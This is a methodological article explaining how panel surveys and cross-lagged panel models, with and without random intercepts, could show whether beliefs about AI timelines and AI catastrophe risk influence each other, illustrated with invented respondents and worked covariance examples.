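# Panel surveys and cross-lagged models for studying how beliefs about AI risk change

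## What can following the same people show that a single survey cannot?

In a panel survey, researchers question the same people two or more times. Social scientists use panels to study how opinions change and whether a change in one opinion leads to a change in another. They often analyse the answers with cross-lagged models, which predict each of two opinions from earlier answers about both. People who expect powerful artificial intelligence (AI) soon also tend to expect more danger from it. It is unclear why, and researchers can use these methods to investigate.

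Two beliefs illustrate the puzzle. The first is what forecasters call a person's timeline, the date by which they expect human-level AI, or roughly AI that can do people's jobs better and more cheaply than people can. A short timeline means an early date. The second is the probability the person gives to an AI catastrophe, usually human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of the researchers answered one version of the catastrophe question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A mean that far above the median suggests that a minority gave very high estimates, so there is a lot of disagreement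 to explain.

The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which 59 people completed in February 2026 before a summit on existential risk, found a weak link between the two beliefs. The median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, here AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs of 2025) was 2033, and the median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Respondents who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risk estimates, with a correlation of −0.25. Dates therefore account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, and with 59 respondents the correlation is at the edge of statistical significance. People who think AI is distant or harmless seldom become AI safety leaders, which narrows the range of answers and probably weakens the correlation. Nobody gave a date after 2045, so the correlation can't be explained by respondents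 who expected AGI too late to cause either outcome before 2100.

Other views cluster as well. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two groups of beliefs, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Experts who thought future AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think that people could always switch it off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Field asked when people *should* build AGI, so the answers are preferences rather than forecasts. As one would expect, the experts who wanted AGI sooner were less worried.

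### A disposition or an inference

One explanation is that both beliefs come from a disposition, a stable trait or outlook that affects several of a person's views at once. Somebody who pictures future AI as a new kind of agent may find both rapid progress and loss of control easy to imagine, while somebody who pictures a piece of software may find both far-fetched. General pessimism might also influence both beliefs.

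The rival explanation is belief-to-belief inference, in which a change in one belief leads the same person to change another. For example, a researcher tries a new AI system and moves her date from 2045 to 2032. She concludes that this leaves thirteen fewer years for safety research and legislation, so she raises her estimate of the risk of catastrophe. People can also infer dates from risk. Someone who comes to think AI is dangerous may expect governments to slow its development and therefore choose a later date, which would shift the correlation in the opposite direction.

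*The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) draws this distinction by separating two ways a person's attitudes can constrain each other. Static constraint is how well an observer could predict a person's other attitudes from one of them. Dynamic constraint is the probability that a change in one attitude would, from that person's own point of view, require a compensating change in others. The correlation among the AI safety leaders is static constraint, while the claim that they infer one belief from another is about dynamic constraint.

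Converse also described several ways static constraint can arise without anyone reasoning from one belief to another. A few "crowning postures", broad premises about human beings and society, can hold many narrower opinions together. People in the same social position share interests and information, and so come to share combinations of opinions. Ideas also spread in packages, so people learn that two beliefs belong together, often without learning why. This last possibility seems quite likely for AI, since a newcomer to AI safety may well find short timelines and high risk estimates in the same reading list and adopt both. She has not inferred one from the other, and as long as she stays in the same circles, the common source of her beliefs behaves much like a disposition.

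People do draw inferences between their beliefs, at least where the connection is strictly logical. Converse recounts an experiment by McGuire, who scattered the propositions of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students without mentioning that they were connected. When the students took it again a week later, their answers were measurably more consistent, apparently just because they had thought about the propositions. But "a 30% chance of catastrophe" does not follow logically from "human-level AI by 2035". A person needs further premises about how hard AI is to control and how fast institutions react, and may never consider the two beliefs together.

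A single survey can show that two things are correlated, but not whether one causes the other or something else causes both. In Field's survey of 111 experts, those who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation, were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be right, but people who find the risks implausible may also not bother to read about them, or a third factor, such as choosing a career in safety research, may explain both.

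### Three ways to survey opinion over time

A single survey cannot show how beliefs change, however many people it asks. To measure change, researchers repeat the survey, and each round is called a wave. A repeated cross-section asks new respondents the same questions in each wave, while a panel returns to the people who answered before, as the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does with AI experts.

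Suppose that four invented people say, in three successive years, when they expect human-level AI:

| Respondent | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 |
| Ben | 2050 | 2045 | 2035 |
| Chloe | 2035 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Dev | 2045 | 2050 | 2030 |
| **Group average** | **2040** | **2040** | **2040** |

Every column contains the same four dates, so the average and the spread of opinion stay the same across waves. Yet all four people changed their answer from each wave to the next. Ana went from the earliest date to the second latest, and Chloe and Dev each moved by twenty years between waves 2 and 3. A researcher who drew a fresh sample each year from a population of such people would reasonably report that the group's opinion was stable, but would miss that everyone in it had changed their answer.

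Elkasabi, Suzer-Gurtekin and Chen, in *A framework for sample size calculations in longitudinal surveys*, distinguish gross change, the movement of individual members, from net change, the movement of the aggregate. A repeated cross-section measures only net change. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Measuring labor force flows* (1985) gives the example of a month in which unemployment falls from 5.0 to 4.9 million. That fall could result from 300,000 people leaving unemployment and 200,000 entering it, or from turnover in the millions.

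A repeated cross-section can be better than a panel for measuring net change. It includes people who recently joined the population, whereas a panel that began in 2022 has no one who entered AI research in 2025 unless its organisers recruit again. That gap is a drawback in a fast-growing field. But deciding between a disposition and inference requires studying what happens among one person's beliefs, so the researcher has to know who gave which answers.

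### Differences between people and changes within them

Four more invented respondents give both a date and a probability of catastrophe:

| Respondent | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Typical date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elif | 2030, 40% | 2034, 40% | 2029, 40% | 2031 |
| Farid | 2038, 20% | 2036, 20% | 2040, 20% | 2038 |
| Grace | 2048, 10% | 2052, 10% | 2047, 10% | 2049 |
| Hugo | 2060, 2% | 2055, 2% | 2062, 2% | 2059 |

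At every wave, people with earlier dates report higher risk. A survey in any one of the three years would show a strong correlation, and repeating it in all three would show the same correlation each time. But within each person's row, the date and the risk estimate don't move together. Elif's date moves four years later and then five years earlier, while her risk estimate stays at 40%.

The table contains two kinds of variation. A between-person difference is a difference in people's typical levels of a belief. For example, Elif's typical date is 28 years earlier than Hugo's. A within-person change is a person's departure from their own typical level at a given wave. At wave 2, Elif's date was three years later than her typical date but about ten years earlier than the group's average for that wave. Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025), in *Intra-individual versus inter-individual correlation*, make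 the same point about repeated measurements in general. In their example, one answer lies below the person's own average and above the group's, so a correlation depends on which average the researcher measures from.

In the table, the whole correlation comes from differences between people, which is the pattern a disposition would produce. If inference had been at work, wave 1 could have looked the same, but after wave 1 Elif's risk estimate should have dropped somewhat when her date moved back, and Hugo's should have risen when his moved forward.

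Someone may revise the date when they expect advanced AI in spring, but not work out what that means for the risk until autumn. A panel measures both beliefs repeatedly, with an interval called the lag between measurements, so a researcher can check which belief changed first. *A guide to improve your causal inferences from observational data* lists three conditions for calling one variable a cause of another: the two vary together, the cause comes before the effect, and no third factor explains the connection. A single survey of current beliefs can provide evidence only for the first condition, while a panel can also provide evidence for the second. The third is still difficult to establish because a startling new AI system could separately change a person's expected date and risk estimate. For this reason, Usami (2022) warns in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*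 against treating every within-person relation as causal.

Elif's risk estimate stayed at 40%, but she may have reasoned from a short timeline to a high risk years before the first wave and never reconsidered. A panel can show that her estimate does not change with her timeline now, but not how she first arrived at it.

The correlation between two variables across people can have the opposite sign from the correlation within a person. *Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* uses the example of typing. People who type faster make fewer errors, because skilled typists are both quick and accurate, but a person who has to type faster than usual makes more. Something similar could happen with beliefs about AI. After a serious accident, a respondent might raise her risk estimate and also move her date later because she expects regulators to step in. Her later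 date would then go with a higher risk estimate, although across the group later dates go with lower estimates.

A weak correlation in a single survey is also inconclusive. Hamaker (2024), in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, shows that such a correlation combines the between-person and within-person correlations, in proportions that depend on how much of the variation in each variable is stable. The result can be weaker than either one. In one of Hamaker's examples, the between-person correlation is 0.5 and the within-person correlation is 0.32, but stable differences make up a tenth of the variation in one variable and nine tenths in the other. A single survey would then find a correlation of about 0.25. The correlation between dates and risk among the AI safety leaders is about the same size, ignoring the sign, and it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the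 two are barely related.

### Why the answer matters

If beliefs about AI follow one another, evidence that changes one belief should change the others. A run of results that led people to expect AGI sooner would raise their estimates of risk, and perhaps their support for precautions. If a disposition drives the beliefs, the same evidence might change people's timelines but not their other beliefs. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Those with later dates leaned clearly towards spending less. Whether a shift in timelines would also change spending depends on which explanation is right.

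Research on political attitudes gives some reason to doubt that changing one belief would change related ones. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, ran survey experiments with members of the public and political elites, and found that changing one attitude need not change related ones, even among people whose attitudes are correlated. Keskinturk, in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, gave about 2,400 people information on either income inequality or social mobility in the United States. Their beliefs about that topic changed, but their beliefs about the other did not detectably change, even when they were told that the two might be connected. The estimates were too imprecise to exclude a small effect. In Field's survey, experts rated the same nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts, two of which warned about advanced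 AI, and their answers barely changed.

Panel data on single opinions suggest something similar. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) compared two accounts of how a person answers the same question year after year. In the active updating account, each answer starts from the last one, and new considerations can change it lastingly. The settled dispositions account holds that answers vary around a fixed baseline, and it fitted better across 183 items from a large American survey. This shows that most opinions are stable, but not that one disposition lies behind several of them. The result may also partly reflect the short span of the panels, because *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer-running panels that attitudes change after major life transitions.

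It is hard to say how far these findings apply to AI. Most Americans have had decades to settle their views on inequality or working mothers, and few have ever had to put a number on them. Beliefs about AI timelines are newer, the evidence changes from month to month, and some of the people who hold them regularly work out what one forecast implies for another. Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change somewhat more often in younger people and in beliefs about high-profile issues. The experiments also mostly measured beliefs shortly after people saw new information. They would miss an inference that takes people six months to draw, which a panel with waves six months apart might detect.

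## How do cross-lagged models work, and what does the random intercept add?

The most widely used cross-lagged model is the cross-lagged panel model (CLPM), which uses answers from one wave earlier. To keep the signs simple, suppose that researchers score timelines by soonness, so that a higher number means an earlier date for human-level AI. People with high soonness then tend to give high risk estimates. The model has one equation for each belief:

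> Soonness now = constant + *a* × soonness before + *b* × risk before + residual

> Risk now = constant + *c* × soonness before + *d* × risk before + residual

Each equation has its own constant, which accounts for changes in the group's average, and its own residual, the part of the answer that earlier answers don't predict. The residuals may correlate, since news between two waves can change both beliefs.

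The coefficients *a* and *d* are the autoregressive effects, which in this model mostly show how far people keep their places relative to one another. If *a* is high, most of the people who gave the earliest dates last year give the earliest dates again this year. The cross-lagged effects are *b* and *c*. If *c* is positive, then among respondents who all put the risk of catastrophe at 20% last year, those who gave earlier dates tend to give higher risk estimates this year. The coefficient *b* shows whether last year's risk estimates predict this year's timelines among people who gave the same date last year.

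Researchers used to compare the correlation between soonness at wave 1 and risk at wave 2 with the correlation between risk at wave 1 and soonness at wave 2. Critics objected to this method from around 1980, and the CLPM, which improves on it by holding the earlier answer constant, then became the standard. Usami cites a review of 270 studies of mutual influence in medicine and psychology, more than 90% of which used the CLPM. Someone who applied it to AI beliefs and found a clearly positive *c* might conclude that people infer danger from short timelines.

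### How stable traits produce a false effect

*A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) showed that that conclusion can be wrong whenever part of what people answer is stable. A large invented panel in which nobody ever infers one belief from the other illustrates the problem. Each score has a variance of 1, of which 60% comes from a stable trait and 40% from things that affect one belief on one occasion, such as an article the respondent read that morning. The soonness trait and the risk trait correlate at 0.8.

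These assumptions fix all the correlations. A person's soonness scores at two waves have only the trait in common, so they correlate at 0.60. Soonness and risk have in common only what their traits share, which is 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48, whether the two answers come from the same wave or from different ones:

| | Soonness, wave 1 | Risk, wave 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Soonness, wave 1** | 1 | 0.48 |
| **Risk, wave 1** | 0.48 | 1 |
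| **Soonness, wave 2** | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| **Risk, wave 2** | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The CLPM has to reproduce the bottom row with *c* and *d*. Risk at wave 2 correlates with soonness at wave 1 directly through *c*, and indirectly because soonness and risk already went together at wave 1. It correlates with earlier risk in the corresponding way. That gives two equations:

> *c* + 0.48 × *d* = 0.48

> 0.48 × *c* + *d* = 0.60

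Substituting *d* = 0.60 − 0.48 × *c* into the first equation gives 0.7696 × *c* = 0.192, so *c* is about 0.25 and *d* about 0.48. The table is symmetrical, so *b* is also about 0.25. A researcher would report that timelines and risk estimates reinforce each other, even though neither influences the other in this population. A larger sample would make the estimates more precise but would not correct them. With 100 respondents and two waves, the false effect would be statistically significant by the usual test about four times in five.

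Suppose Ines and Jonas both put the risk at 20% at wave 1, but Ines expects human-level AI very soon and Jonas expects it very late. People with shorter timelines tend to give higher risk estimates, so 20% was probably low for Ines and high for Jonas. At wave 2, both are likely to move back towards their usual levels, Ines upwards and Jonas downwards. Ines's short timeline therefore helps to predict her rise without causing it. Controlling for the wave 1 risk answer does not prevent this, because a single answer is an imperfect guide to a person's usual level.

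The size of the false effect doesn't depend much on the assumed stable share of 60%. With the same trait correlation, it would be 0.18 if the stable share were 30%, and 0.15 if it were 90%. Measured shares in other fields vary widely. Among Tokyo adolescents, Usami estimated 24.5% for depressive symptoms, 54.5% for sleep duration and 74.8% for body mass index. Mulder (2023), in *Power Analysis for the Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model*, cites 56% and 59% for students' self-alienation and lack of academic motivation. The stable share for beliefs about AI could plausibly fall anywhere in that range.

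Cao (2026), in *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model*, showed that if departures fade at least partly between waves, the false effect disappears only if risk and soonness have the same relationship within people as between them. In the invented panel, the passing influences on the two beliefs would also have to correlate at 0.8. Researchers can't assume this in advance, because finding out whether the two relationships match is much of the panel's purpose.

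The CLPM can also hide a real effect or reverse its sign. One of Cao's examples can be applied to AI beliefs. Suppose that people who become more worried than usual come to expect regulation and so move their dates later, with a true *b* of −0.10, while timelines have no effect on risk estimates. Suppose also that half the variation in each belief is stable, the stable parts correlate at 0.5, and half of any departure from a person's usual level carries over to the next wave. The CLPM then estimates *b* at +0.01 and the nonexistent effect of timelines on risk estimates at +0.07. If the true *b* were −0.05, the CLPM would estimate it at +0.04. Simulations in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* (2023) also showed that, under realistic assumptions, the CLPM was very likely to produce effects that did not exist and sometimes understated real ones.

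### Separating the stable level from the departure

The alternative that Hamaker and colleagues proposed, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model (RI-CLPM), divides every answer into three parts before it looks for lagged effects:

> Answer = wave mean + random intercept + departure

The wave mean is the group's average answer at that wave. If a new AI system leads everybody to give dates two years earlier, the model counts that shift in the wave mean. The random intercept is the distance between a person's stable level and the group's average, and it stays the same at every wave. The departure is what remains of the person's answer after subtracting the wave mean and the random intercept. Elif, in the invented panel above, gave the date 2034 at wave 2, when the group's average was about 2044. Her typical date is about 13 years earlier than the average, so her expected date was 2031,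 and her departure is 3 years later than that.

The lagged equations look like those of the CLPM but apply only to the departures:

> Soonness departure now = *a* × soonness departure before + *b* × risk departure before + residual

> Risk departure now = *c* × soonness departure before + *d* × risk departure before + residual

They need no constants, because departures average zero at each wave.

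The model allows the random intercepts for soonness and risk to correlate, as well as the two departures at the first wave and the two residuals within each later wave. It does not allow the random intercepts to correlate with the departures. This restriction is reasonable if the panel begins at an arbitrary moment in people's thinking, but less so for recruits who have only just met the arguments about AI risk and are still moving towards a settled view. Usami notes that a researcher with four waves could drop the restriction, but the trait's contribution would then vary from wave to wave, and the trait would be hard to describe as a stable difference.

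Because the random intercepts now capture lasting differences in rank, the autoregressive effect *a* shows only whether a departure from a person's usual answer persists. Someone who has answered 2040 for years, says 2035 after an impressive product launch and then returns to 2040 has very stable beliefs but no carry-over. Autoregressive effects are therefore usually smaller than in the CLPM, and a small one doesn't show that the answers are unreliable.

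"Stable" here means stable for the length of the panel. In an eighteen-month panel, a conviction that someone formed two years ago and will abandon five years from now counts as part of the random intercept. Researchers still disagree about whether removing so much from the analysis is a good idea.

The software doesn't need to estimate each person's intercept, only how much the intercepts vary and how strongly they are correlated. It usually does this by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed answers most probable. Cao derived the exact conditions that these estimates satisfy when everyone answers at every wave. The best estimates of the wave means are then the sample averages, and everything else depends on the variances and covariances. So if everyone moved their dates five years earlier at one wave and raised their risk estimates by ten points at the next, the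 estimated lagged effects would not change, because the model uses only the differences in how people moved. A common cause could explain such a shift as well as inference from dates to risk could, though most readers would see it as striking evidence of inference.

### The same example with a random intercept

A third wave of the invented panel shows the problem with the CLPM. Soonness at wave 1 still correlates at 0.60 with soonness at wave 3 and at 0.48 with risk at wave 3, because traits stay the same across waves. In the CLPM, the first wave can affect the third only through the second, so the correlations it implies between them have to shrink. For soonness, the estimates above imply a correlation of 0.48 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.48, or about 0.41, compared with 0.60 in the data. For risk, they imply 0.38, compared with 0.48 in the data.

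Cao gives a method for recovering the parameters of the RI-CLPM by hand from the rate at which covariances with the first wave fall, when the lagged effects are the same between all waves. Soonness at wave 1 has a covariance of 1 with itself and 0.60 with soonness at both wave 2 and wave 3, so the covariance falls by 0.40 and then by 0. If departures carried over, some of their effect would remain at wave 2 and fade by wave 3, and the covariance would fall again. It doesn't, so *a* is 0 ÷ 0.40 = 0. The same goes for *d*. The covariance between soonness and risk is 0.48 at every distance, so both cross-lagged effects are also zero.

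With no carry-over, any remaining association between waves must come from stable differences between people. Each random intercept has a variance of 0.60 and their covariance is 0.48, so they correlate at 0.48 ÷ 0.60 = 0.8. The model has recovered the assumptions used to build the example.

Suppose people do infer risk from timelines, with a true *c* of 0.30 and everything else as before. Soonness at wave 1 would correlate at 0.48 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.60 with risk at wave 2, then return to the stable correlation of 0.48 with risk at wave 3. The correlation between earlier risk and later soonness would show no such temporary rise. The RI-CLPM would correctly estimate 0.30 for the effect of soonness on risk and zero for the reverse effect, while the CLPM would estimate 0.41 and 0.25.

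The CLPM can overstate or understate a cross-lagged effect. *Are Cross-Lagged Effect Estimates Larger in the Traditional Cross-Lagged Panel Model* (2026) gives a formula, quoted by Cao, under which the CLPM overstates *c* in this example when the true value is below about 0.52 and understates it when the true value is higher. In real data, the CLPM and the RI-CLPM often give different results. Usami fitted both to six waves of answers from 4,671 young people in Minnesota about smoking in films and their own smoking. The models differed on the size, statistical significance and even the sign of the cross-lagged effects, and the RI-CLPM fitted better.

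### Why the model needs three waves

A model is identified if only one set of values could have produced the observed variances and covariances. It can't be identified if it has more unknowns than there are observed quantities to determine them. Two beliefs at two waves make four scores, which have 4 variances and 6 covariances, 10 in all. The RI-CLPM then has 13 unknowns:

- 3 for the random intercepts (two variances and a covariance)
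- 3 for the departures at the first wave
- 4 lagged effects
- 3 for the residuals at the second wave

Each further wave brings 7 more unknowns, four lagged effects and three for the residuals, but the number of variances and covariances grows faster:

| Waves | Variances and covariances | Unknowns in the CLPM | Unknowns in the RI-CLPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 21 | 17 | 20 |
| 4 | 36 | 24 | 27 |
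| 5 | 55 | 31 | 34 |

With two waves, the CLPM has as many unknowns as observed variances and covariances, so it fits any data perfectly and researchers can't use its fit to detect a missing trait. With three waves, the RI-CLPM has one fewer unknown than observed variances and covariances.

Two waves of data cannot show why answers are stable. A correlation of 0.60 between them could arise because people have stable levels or because their departures from those levels last. A third wave separates the explanations, because the correlation with wave 1 stays the same over time if people have stable levels and shrinks if departures carry over. Extra questions about the respondents don't replace a third wave. Muthen (2018), in *Hamaker RI-CLPM input*, posted Hamaker's code for the model on a software forum, where one user tried to run it on two waves with age, sex and body mass index added. Hamaker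 replied that these additions might provide enough observations for the number of unknowns, but that the data probably still could not distinguish the two kinds of stability. In the review that Usami cites, 39% of the 270 studies had only two waves.

Cao proved that the unrestricted model is never identified with two waves. If the lagged effects are the same between all waves, three waves are enough unless some departure, or some combination of departures in the two beliefs, carries over in full. A departure that never fades looks the same in the data as a trait that was there from the start. This exception matters for AI beliefs because full carry-over is the extreme case of Kiley and Vaisey's active updating account, in which people keep every revision for good. The model is therefore best at separating traits from changes when people return to a settled level.

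Trouble begins well before carry-over is complete. Take a single belief with a stable share of 60%, where half of any departure carries over to the next wave. Answers at wave 1 correlate at 0.80 with answers at wave 2 and at 0.70 with answers at wave 3. The two falls are 0.20 and 0.10, and their ratio gives the right carry-over of 0.5. In a sample of 100 people, though, a correlation of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.05. Keeping the first correlation at 0.80 and letting only the second one vary gives very different answers:

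| Correlation between waves 1 and 3 | Estimated carry-over | Estimated stable share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 73% |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 0.65 | 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.62 | 0.90 | −100% |

An ordinary sampling error moves the estimated stable share from 60% to 20%, and a slightly larger one gives an impossible negative variance. A full analysis also uses the correlation between waves 2 and 3 and the answers about the other belief, so its estimates should be somewhat steadier. But it still separates trait from carry-over using small differences between correlations, and every lagged effect in the model depends on that separation.

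### When the estimates fail

Sometimes the software finds no solution, or finds an impossible one, with a negative variance or a correlation above 1. Mulder (2024), in *Structural Equation Modeling for Description, Prediction, and Causation*, simulated panels in which 30% of the variation was stable and then fitted the correct model to them. With three waves and 200 respondents, 8 of 100 simulated panels gave impossible estimates, probably because of the variance of a random intercept. With 500 respondents, 2 did. More waves and more people reduce the problem but don't always remove it. The RI-CLPM gave impossible estimates even for the 4,671 young people in Minnesota until Usami held the variances and covariance of the residuals constant over time.

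Hamaker told a forum user whose model gave a negative random-intercept variance that the model was probably too complex for the data. The user could conclude that people did not differ stably on that variable, fix the variance at zero and keep the random intercept for the other variable. That is sensible in a large sample but risky in a small one, because the estimate came out negative in some of Mulder's simulated panels even though people in them did differ stably. Removing a random intercept that belongs in the model could bring back part of the false cross-lagged effect. An analyst of a small panel on AI risk beliefs would do better to report the results with and without the random intercept.

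Another remedy is bounded estimation, which stops the software from searching far outside the range of possible values. *powRICLPM*, a program that simulates planned panels, offers this as an option. Without it, the program drops impossible estimates from its results, so anyone planning a small panel should check how many simulated runs it dropped before trusting the rest.

### What the estimates would mean for beliefs about AI

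Suppose that an AI panel avoids these problems and the RI-CLPM gives believable results. Each estimate would then describe something different about how timelines and risk estimates go together:

| Estimate | What a clearly positive value would mean |
|---|---|
| Variance of a random intercept | Some people consistently give earlier dates, or higher risk estimates, than others for as long as the panel runs. |
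| Correlation between the random intercepts | People who typically expect AI sooner also typically expect more danger from it. |
| Autoregressive effect | Someone whose answer is unusual for them at one wave tends to give an answer that is unusual in the same direction at the next. |
| Cross-lagged effect from soonness to risk (*c*) | Someone whose date is earlier than usual for them tends to give a higher risk estimate than their usual one at the next wave. |
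| Cross-lagged effect from risk to soonness (*b*) | Someone who is more worried than usual tends to give an earlier date than usual at the next wave. A negative value would fit the idea that danger brings regulation and delay. |
| Correlation between residuals | Unexpected changes in the two beliefs tend to occur between the same two waves, with no sign of which came first. |

If a shared disposition alone links beliefs about timelines and risk, the random intercepts should be strongly correlated and the cross-lagged effects should be near zero. If people infer risk from timelines, *c* should be positive. Both explanations could be true, and the model can show both patterns. But a strong correlation between intercepts does not prove that there is a disposition, since it could also come from inferences people drew before the panel began.

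Cross-lagged models can also miss quick inferences. If a researcher changes her date in March and her risk estimate the same evening, a survey in June records both changes together. They add to the correlation between residuals, which can't show whether she inferred one from the other or a news story changed both beliefs separately. With waves six months apart, *c* mainly captures inferences that take months to complete, or quick ones whose effects are still growing. A positive *c* doesn't prove inference either. *Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models* (Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which the RI-CLPM also produced false effects when a shared state influenced both variables and lasted from wave to wave, as a spell of general gloom might.

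The estimates are also averages. Mulder lists among the model's assumptions that the lagged effects are the same for everyone and that relations are linear. Suppose half the respondents become more worried when their timelines shorten, while the other half become less worried because they think a known technology is easier to control than an unknown one. The average effect could be zero even though everyone is drawing inferences from their timelines. Linearity is doubtful for probabilities, because a rise of two percentage points triples an estimate of 1% but hardly changes an estimate of 60%. The model also assumes roughly normal residuals, but risk estimates tend to cluster at the low end, with a few very high ones. Analysing the logarithm of the odds instead of the percentage would help with both problems, though answers of exactly 0% or 100% would need separate treatment.

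### Equal effects and comparable units

Researchers can simplify the model by requiring some values to be the same across waves. In a three-wave panel, setting the lagged effects equal reduces the number of unknowns from 20 to 16, and also setting the residual variances and covariances equal reduces it to 13. With both restrictions, the number stays at 13 however many waves are added. *Analytical Wald Power for Lagged Coefficients* (Cao, 2026) uses this version to study how panels should balance the number of participants against the number of waves. Fewer unknowns generally give steadier estimates, which would be a strong reason to restrict the model in a small panel of AI experts.

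Setting the lagged effects equal across waves makes sense only if the waves are equally far apart, because the size of a lagged effect depends on the time it has had to develop and fade. When a forum user had gaps of about 10.5 and 13.5 months, Hamaker advised against this restriction and recommended estimating the effects separately, then converting them to a common interval, such as twelve months. Even with equal gaps, the effects may differ when the subject is AI, because a half-year with a major release or a widely reported accident could lead people to connect timelines with danger more than a quiet half-year would. Researchers can test the restriction by fitting the model with and without it and checking whether it makes the fit significantly worse. In a small sample, however, this test would miss all but large differences, so finding none is weak evidence that the effects are equal.

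The basic model also gives the random intercept the same weight at every wave, so stable differences between people can't grow or shrink in the model. In reality, they might well grow if AI became a partisan issue and people with opposite outlooks moved further apart. Checking whether they do requires at least four waves.

In raw units, *c* is in percentage points of risk per year of soonness and *b* is in years per percentage point, so their sizes can't be meaningfully compared. Standardising puts both on a common scale by multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of the predictor and dividing by that of the outcome. The RI-CLPM uses the standard deviations of the departures, as Hamaker confirmed in Muthen's thread, whereas the CLPM uses those of the whole scores.

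The choice of standard deviation can change how large a standardised effect looks. Suppose giving a date one year earlier than usual leads to a risk estimate 0.2 points higher than usual at the next wave. If the standard deviation around people's own usual levels is 5 years for dates and 4 points for risk estimates, the standardised effect is 0.2 × 5 ÷ 4 = 0.25. Differences between people are much larger, so the standard deviations of the whole scores might be 15 years and 20 points, and the same raw effect would standardise to 0.15. Both numbers are correct, and the 0.25 describes a one-point rise in risk after a date five years earlier than usual. Standardised effects can also differ between waves when the raw effects are equal, because people's answers varied more at one wave than at another.

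### More questions and more information about people

Mulder describes three extensions of the basic model, developed with Hamaker. One adds characteristics that don't change during the panel, either as predictors of the stable levels or as later outcomes. An AI survey could ask at the start whether respondents think of future AI as a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, the division Field found among experts. If the answer predicted both random intercepts and accounted for most of their correlation, that would be good evidence about what the disposition consists of. The basic model can show that the stable levels are correlated but can't explain the correlation.

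In another extension, analysts fit the model to several groups at once and test whether the lagged effects differ between them. They could compare people who work on AI safety, who may often think about how timelines affect risk, with other AI researchers. This partly addresses the worry that opposite effects cancel out, if the analysts can guess in advance which people reason differently.

The third uses multiple indicators, asking several questions about each belief. For risk, respondents might give a probability of human extinction, a probability of permanent loss of control and a rating of how worried they are. At each wave, the model separates what the answers have in common from what is specific to one question, including slips and careless rounding. The basic RI-CLPM does not do this. Hamaker's code fixes measurement error at zero, so if someone types 30% when she means 3%, the model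 treats the mistake as a real departure from her usual level.

Researchers can give each question its own random intercept, or give one to the belief that the questions share. The second version is simpler, but it assumes that the questions correlate between people in the same way as they do within a person over time. Both versions also require the questions to relate to the belief in the same way in every wave, which is hard to achieve in AI surveys. A respondent who in 2023 took "artificial general intelligence" to mean a machine that could replace any office worker may have something more ambitious in mind by 2026, when systems already do much of that work. Their forecast date for artificial general intelligence would then move later with no change in what they expect to happen. Asking about concrete achievements alongside the general term could help researchers detect this.

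Researchers can also estimate measurement error from a single question about each belief, but this takes many more waves. Four waves provide enough data for the number of unknowns, but Hamaker suggests about eight or more in practice, and Usami cites a figure of around ten. Two or three questions about each belief are probably easier to get from a panel of busy AI experts than five more waves.

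## Should stable differences between people be removed at all?

The RI-CLPM sets aside lasting differences between people before it estimates any lagged effect. Some methodologists object that many theories are about those differences. Hamaker (2023) reports in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* that psychologists still disagree over this, although models that separate differences between people from changes within a person are rapidly gaining popularity.

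### The case for keeping the differences

Orth, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Prospective Effects in Longitudinal Research*, defend the CLPM for studying whether differences between people predict later outcomes. One of their examples is warm parenting. Psychologists would expect children of warm parents to develop higher self-esteem than children of cooler ones, and most warm parents stay warm. If a parent's warmth hardly varies from year to year, the RI-CLPM puts nearly all of it into the random intercept. That leaves almost no departures from the parent's average to explain the child's self-esteem, so the cross-lagged effect would not show warmth's influence even if it were large.

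Something similar could happen with beliefs about AI. Suppose Lena expects human-level AI by 2032 at every wave of a panel, and grows more worried each year because the date is closer and the safety problems remain unsolved. Her timeline raises her risk estimate, but it never departs from its usual value, so the RI-CLPM can't detect the effect. The CLPM could, because among people who gave the same risk estimate last year, those with short timelines would tend to give higher estimates this year.

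Orth and colleagues also object that the RI-CLPM finds only temporary effects, since people in the model keep returning to their usual level. This is slightly too strong, because a departure can outlast the panel if its carry-over is close to 1, although it is then hard to distinguish from a trait in the model. Still, a "usual level" poorly describes someone who changes her mind for good. For example, a respondent who answers 2045, 2032 and 2032 has an average date of about 2036, which she never gave.

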